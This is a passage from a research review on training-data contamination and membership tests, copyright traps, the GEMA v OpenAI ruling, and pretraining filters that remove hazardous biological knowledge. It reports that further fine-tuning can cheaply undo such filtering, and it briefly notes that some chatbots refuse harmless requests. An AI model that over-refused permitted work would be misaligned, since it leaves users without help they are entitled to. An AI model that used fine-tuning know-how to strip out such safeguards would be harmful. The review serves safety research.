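*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that contain the canary string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably produce it and concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

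A model's ability to recite the string doesn't show that it trained on the test questions. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes that people also quote the string in blog posts and forum threads about AI testing, so a model could learn it there without seeing a test question. It also reports that Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company filters its data by searching for the test questions, not for the string. Even if that filter removed every page with a test question, it would keep pages that only discuss the string, and Gemini could still recite it.

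A model's ability to recite the protected files is better evidence of what it learned. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which GPT-4-base, a version without chatbot training, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks. OpenAI had said in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench accidentally entered GPT-4's training data.

Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic writes in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, that it filtered out documents containing the BIG-bench string. A page that broke the string across two lines might have escaped the filter, but this is a guess. Anthropic does describe a similar failure, in which its filters missed questions from a mathematics competition that were formatted in an unexpected way, so the questions stayed in the training data. On one of them, the model reached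 the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add the two numbers. They come to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer.

A publisher could put a canary string in its articles, but the best string for filtering is a poor one for detecting whether a model trained on them. Some developers already filter for the BIG-bench string, so adding it to an article might keep the article out of their corpora. But outsiders couldn't use it to tell whether a model had trained on the article, because the string is on so many other pages. A new string would be specific to the article, but no developer would know to filter for it, and a model would probably not memorise it from one page.

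*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same marker on its public and private test questions. If a model recites the marker and its developer never had access to the public files, this is meant to show that the private ones leaked. But outsiders seldom know what a developer hasn't collected, so a separate marker for each set would be more informative.

The benchmark's detector accepts near matches as well as exact ones, in case a model gets a character wrong. Only six of the marker's 28 characters look random, and the rest spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". The chance of guessing all six is about one in 17 million. But a model that had learned only the naming pattern could get the other 22 right, for a similarity of 79%, so the threshold for a near match has to be higher than that.

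### Copyright traps

Meeus and colleagues hid a different artificial passage, called a trap, in each of several thousand old books, much as mapmakers used to draw invented streets so that they could recognise copies. They included the books in CroissantLLM's 3 trillion tokens of training data and left out similar passages generated in the same way. Because chance alone decided which passages the model saw, differences in date or style can't explain the results.

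The table gives the AUC for the best method, which compares the model's loss with that of a reference model.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies were reasonably detectable. The model was trained on the books twice, so 1,000 copies meant about 2,000 exposures. The average book in the collection had 98,000 tokens, so repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times would roughly double the book's length.

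Even an AUC of 0.748 is too low to prove anything from one trap, because the unused passage would look more familiar to the model than the trap about a quarter of the time. A publisher with many traps could combine the results. If 20 texts each had a trap and an unused counterpart, the trap should look more familiar in about 15 of the 20 pairs. A result of 15 or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

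A website can hide text from its readers, so it can include 1,000 copies of nonsense that readers would not tolerate in a book. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page, and Apache Nutch, the crawling software that Common Crawl uses, collected it. A large news site could spread copies of one trap over thousands of articles.

Developers could remove the copies by deleting repeated passages. Shilov and colleagues therefore propose fuzzy traps, in which each copy differs slightly. Based on their estimates of how effective altered copies are, replacing 10 of every 100 tokens would raise the number of copies needed from 1,000 to roughly 1,600. They acknowledge that quality filters, or a developer looking for the traps, might still remove them. The numbers from CroissantLLM don't apply directly to today's much larger models and corpora.

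Traps could reveal more about an opt-out than ordinary text can. If a publisher adds a trap only after opting out, a model can't have learned it from an older crawl. Reposting by hand is also an unlikely source, because someone who copies the visible words of an article into a blog post will usually leave the hidden text behind. The remaining sources would include a crawler that ignored the opt-out, a mirror made by software and a data supplier. Showing each crawler a different trap, as Seiden and colleagues suggest doing with invented facts, could narrow these down.

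### Song lyrics in a Munich court

GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as for a song's refrain. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that memorising the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers both infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

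The judges in *GEMA v OpenAI* found that comparing the original lyrics with ChatGPT's output was enough to establish memorisation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). They ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, because both sides agreed that it had.

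That agreement does not show where OpenAI found the lyrics. The words of a hit song appear on lyrics sites, fan pages and forums. ChatGPT could recite them whether a crawler ignored an opt-out or OpenAI obeyed every opt-out it encountered and collected the lyrics elsewhere. Models memorise a text more easily when it has been widely copied, but the copies also make its source harder to identify. The texts that give the clearest evidence of learning therefore tend to be the least useful for judging whether an opt-out worked.

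GEMA relied on a formal opt-out from the text and data mining exception. But the court held that memorising and reproducing the lyrics fell outside the exception, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. So GEMA's victory on this point didn't depend on its opt-out.

The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union may clarify some of the same questions.

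### Positive tests, negative tests and the missing comparison

A convincing positive result from a test with web search switched off shows that the model was trained on the text or on near-copies of it. It doesn't show when the developer collected the text or from which site, so it can't prove that anyone ignored an opt-out.

A negative test shows less than a positive one. The model may have trained on the text but retained too little to detect, as CroissantLLM did with most of its books. It may also have memorised the text but refuse to recite it, so a refusal is no evidence that an opt-out kept the text out of the training data. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) asked a range of chatbots for copyrighted passages and found signs that some developers had trained their models to withhold them. This training generally worked but sometimes failed unpredictably, and GPT models also tended to refuse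 harmless requests.

Measuring the effect of an opt-out requires comparing the same model trained with and without the opted-out pages, so even a perfect membership test would not measure it. Only the developer of a commercial model can train the second version, and the company's previous release is a poor substitute.

A large publisher could get closer to isolating the effect of an opt-out by choosing half of its new articles at random, keeping them in a separate folder and opting out only that folder. The two halves would be similar in date, author and style. If a later model recognised the permitted articles more often than the opted-out ones, the opt-out would be the likely cause. None of the studies above did this.

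The experiment would need a great many articles because models retain so little of most texts. Reposts and facts that appear in both halves would shrink the difference. The crawler would also have to follow a partial ban correctly, which GPTBot did not do on the one university site where researchers tested it.

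## Filtering experiments: removing hazardous knowledge by content

Filters that remove documents based on their content can reduce a model's knowledge of a subject almost to the level of guessing, even when they remove no more text than opt-outs do. Developers use these filters mainly to keep models from learning information that could help someone make a weapon, a purpose for which opt-outs are poorly suited.

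### Removing whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from unfiltered text and others from text without documents related to biological threats. The full filter had two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus.

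2. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

For the main pretraining text, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught (8.42% of the total). They used the classifier only in one version of the last training stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

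The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous biological knowledge, without containing any. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

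This result may slightly overstate how well the filter works, because the blocklist came from documents that the test's creators had collected on the same topics. A filter for a hazard that lacks such a collection would probably miss more.

### Removing single tokens

Hazardous passages can also appear in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much that is dangerous, so the researchers filtered out medical content as a stand-in for hazardous content and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

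A classifier rated each token in its context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. The training software then ignored the flagged tokens when it adjusted the model's parameters. In the stricter version, it also replaced them with a placeholder in the model's input.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown:

```
compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model
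                   ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs
                     to predict medical text equally well
```

With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. These ratios look more dramatic than test scores because prediction improves slowly as compute grows, but the exam results also showed a loss of medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse on biology after token filtering and about the same on other subjects.

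The researchers also varied the classifier's threshold, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models lost less knowledge of biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

Filtering had more effect on larger models because they would have learned more from the missing data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on retained subjects stayed small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found it in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters.

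### Containing what a filter misses

Documents that a filter fails to flag stay in the training data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (December 2025) tested a way to limit their effect, called knowledge localisation. They reserved a small part of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject and let flagged documents adjust only that part. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. Unflagged documents on the subject also tended to adjust the reserved part, because the model was already using it for that subject.

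The first experiment aimed to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. With a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) left unlabelled, the finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Ordinary filtering would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. At any level of general knowledge, localisation removed more biology than either of two filters. One filter deleted only biology articles, and the other also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Localisation slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%. The study is a proof of concept, because the models were very small and the researchers measured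 only how well the models predicted text.

Roland and colleagues built on this work with a method called GRAM, which adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. By switching modules on or off, they got five versions of the model from a single training run. When they labelled only part of the sensitive text, GRAM removed knowledge of the subjects far better than filtering did.

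Anthropic, which had two researchers on the project, writes that it hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude model or tried it on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

### What developers say about their own filters

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

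The filter lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's score above chance. Scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and harmless science didn't fall significantly.

The researchers compared six detection methods on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, did best but cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with a smaller classifier. Having the larger model check what the classifier had flagged slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which the larger model had done well.

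Chen, Tucker and colleagues don't say whether any released Claude model used the filter. Other companies disclose less. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. OpenAI was just as general in 2023, when it told VentureBeat that it removes text that violates its policies.

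Some filters target only content unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later.

### Why these filters have a larger effect than opt-outs

The most likely explanation is that a content filter removes most statements about a subject wherever they appear, while an opt-out leaves those on other sites in place. Under the rule of thumb from BLOOM, accuracy should fall by about 17 percentage points if a filter removes 98% of the documents on a subject, but by less than half a point if opt-outs remove 8% of them.

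The experiments also differ in how much text they removed, how large the models were and what the tests measured, so any of these could be the cause.

| Study | Largest model | Share of training data removed | Effect on the target | Effect on other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.42% of documents | No better than guessing on the harder test | No loss observed |
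| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 3–50% of tokens, in tests of the threshold | Near guessing on medical exams | Slightly worse at biology |
| Shilov, Cloud and colleagues | 254 million | None; 3.7% of tokens confined to reserved parameters | Worse at predicting biology text than with either filter | Learning slowed by 5–6% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.11–4.8% of protein records | Worse predictions about viral proteins | Almost unchanged |

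The share of data removed doesn't explain the difference in effect between content filtering and opt-outs. Opt-outs removed about 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu and left a compliance gap near zero. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed almost the same proportion of their documents. Roland and colleagues got a clear effect by withholding subjects that each made up only about 0.25% of the text. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, removing 42 times as many records made the effect on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large.

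Scale is a more plausible rival explanation, but a content filter can have a large effect even at the scale where opt-outs seemed to have none. O'Brien and colleagues used about 25 times as much training compute per model as Fan and colleagues did in their from-scratch runs, so the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had learned more for a filter to remove. The evidence against scale is Rathi and Radford's largest model, which was about the same size as Fan and colleagues' models and trained on the same corpus, FineWeb-Edu. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, it was trained on some 36 billion tokens, fewer than the 100 billion in Fan and colleagues' runs.

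The choice of test explains part of the contrast. On the *New York Times* questions, removing opted-out sites lowered the model's score from 28.9% to 27.5%, erasing 36% of its margin above chance, compared with 33% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's result is much more certain, however. Its scores have error margins of 0.4 points, so the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its standard error, whereas the *Times* drop is smaller than its standard error. Some opt-out effects may look like zero only because nobody has measured them precisely enough.

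Medicine allows a closer comparison. When Fan and colleagues returned opted-out medical sites to the training data, their model's score on PubMedQA rose by 1.6 points. Rathi and Radford removed medical text wherever it appeared, and their model scored near chance on exam questions. The tests differ, and PubMedQA normally supplies the relevant research abstract, so a model can answer partly by reading. The gap is still large enough to support the explanation.

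A direct test would train three models on different versions of the same corpus: the full corpus, one without the opted-out sites, and one without an equal amount of text on a chosen subject. All three models would then answer the same questions on that subject. None of these studies ran that comparison.

### Missed documents and lost knowledge

A stricter filter misses fewer hazardous documents but removes more harmless ones. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would remove 98, along with about 125 harmless ones.

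A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents misses two if the corpus holds 100, which may not matter. If the corpus holds 10,000, it misses 200, which could be enough for a model to learn a fact that most of them repeat. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for a poor classifier, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

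They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a hazardous skill from the few documents the filter misses. The experiments on models of up to 5 billion parameters show no sign of this, but today's leading models are far larger.

The harmless documents that a filter removes tend to come from neighbouring fields. When Shilov, Cloud and colleagues removed biology articles from their Wikipedia training data, their model became worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment. In Anthropic's experiment, overly strict filters mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

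Some hazardous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. For example, the knowledge needed to attack a computer network overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend one, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such cases as unresolved. Anthropic also writes that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to remove cleanly.

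Filtering also seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as producing insults doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text.

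### Inference from what remains

A filter that removes every statement of a fact may not stop a model from learning it, because models can sometimes infer a fact from scattered hints. How much the model still learns about a filtered subject seems to depend on how much that subject has in common with the remaining text.

Roland and colleagues removed every story about deadlines from a collection of children's stories and trained a small model on the rest. It predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. The filtered model had learned most of what it needed from stories about other topics, which share the same vocabulary and plots.

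Viral proteins overlap less, and knowledge of one family was a poor substitute for data on another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some virus families from the training data, the model became worse at those families but hardly changed on the others. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins still restored part of the lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

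*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how much data that would take.

### Material supplied later

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Live search makes this situation common, because an assistant can find the paper on its own.

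O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the material through a model's search tool could also find it without the model. A capable model might still help a novice understand it. They had more success with extra training that disrupts how the model processes text on the subject. This made the filtered models much less able to use the abstracts, although no combination of defences withstood every combination of attacks.

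When a model's parameters are public, users can try to undo the filtering by training the model further on the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100 in computing, and they restored the lost performance of their own largest protein model for less than $80.

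Those costs don't include finding suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues say the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and these cover only relatively harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. They expect good data on real hazards to be harder to obtain. But most of the relevant data on viral proteins is already public.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when it may work only temporarily. The cost figures support that concern and suggest that restricting the data could do more than filtering it, at least where the data isn't yet public.

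### What a publisher's signal could add

A publisher's opt-out can help most when no other source has the same facts. For example, a laboratory might post on its website the only measurements anyone has made of how hundreds of mutations change a virus.

An ordinary opt-out would be crude even for the rare dataset, because it shows that the owner refuses training but not why. A newspaper that wants a licensing fee and a laboratory worried about misuse would write the same line in robots.txt. If the signal described the content, developers could handle hazardous data much better, since they could remove copies from other sites and keep the data out of later licensing deals.

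A descriptive label would also help with recognising hazardous documents, the weakest part of content filtering. The laboratory knows what its data shows, so nobody would have to infer this with a lightweight classifier. The label could stay with copies of the data, as a canary string does. If only some laboratories used such labels, they could be more useful for knowledge localisation and GRAM than for filtering, because those two methods can work with partial labels.

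But labels work only when developers want to avoid the material. Someone who wants to train a model on hazardous data has no reason to respect a label, and could even use a public one to find the data.

### Viral genomes and Evo 2

Developers of biological sequence models already use source labels to filter training data. Evo 2, a language model for genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Sequence databases record which organism each entry comes from, so developers can identify viruses without using a classifier to interpret text.

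*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats both exclusions as evidence that data controls work. Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans, and ESM3's performance on viral tests fell noticeably. Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on excluded sequences and found that its predictions about other human viruses improved.

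Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion, because no unfiltered version exists. Their own experiment compared filtered and unfiltered versions of another model design, ESM-2. As they increased the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered version's score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the filtered version's score rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

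The average drop combines very different results for different viruses. One family accounted for most of it, and some others barely changed, so a filter may protect least where the model was already weak. The researchers trained each model only once. They also measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm, so the results don't show how much safer filtering makes Evo 2.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as its main test case because the model's developers deliberately excluded some viral sequences from its training data. The paper examines whether further training on viral sequences restores the missing abilities. The main objection to excluding public data from a public model is that anyone can download both and train the model on the missing data.

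### Tiered access to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most dangerous data before it becomes public. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) set out five tiers:

| Level | Type of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
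| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, running their software on a secure computer that holds the data. Only checked results could leave. Hidden markers and decoy records could help trace leaks at the higher levels. The proposal covers only newly created data. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers could appeal decisions to a separate independent body.

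Keeping data behind access controls is an enforced form of source-based exclusion, because data that never reaches the open web can't enter a crawl. Access controls also limit what people can use to retrain a filtered model.

Supporters argue that controlling data would work better than controlling computing power, because computing power is widely available and good biological measurements take expertise and money to produce. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Maiwald and colleagues' results support the idea, since their models became good at a particular viral family only after training on data from that family. Bloomfield and colleagues add that companies could release models more freely if the data needed to misuse them were hard to get.

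Supporters of the proposal assume that models need detailed measurements of what viruses do, though they call this assumption untested. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, restricting new measurements would achieve less, because many sequences are already public.

How much data to restrict is also disputed. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, asks whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader set. A memo from EBRC (2026), an American biotechnology consortium, warns that low-risk records can reveal a pathogen's characteristics when combined. This risk favours broad controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and refining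 the restrictions through regular reviews.

The strongest practical worry is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first and may need the earliest data to do so. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that American committees overseeing access to genetic data can take months to decide, so they want guaranteed deadlines.

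Access controls on data also can't remove what older models have already learned. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) therefore proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves, with checks on who may use the riskier ones. That could work for tools that run on a company's servers, but not for models that people have already downloaded.
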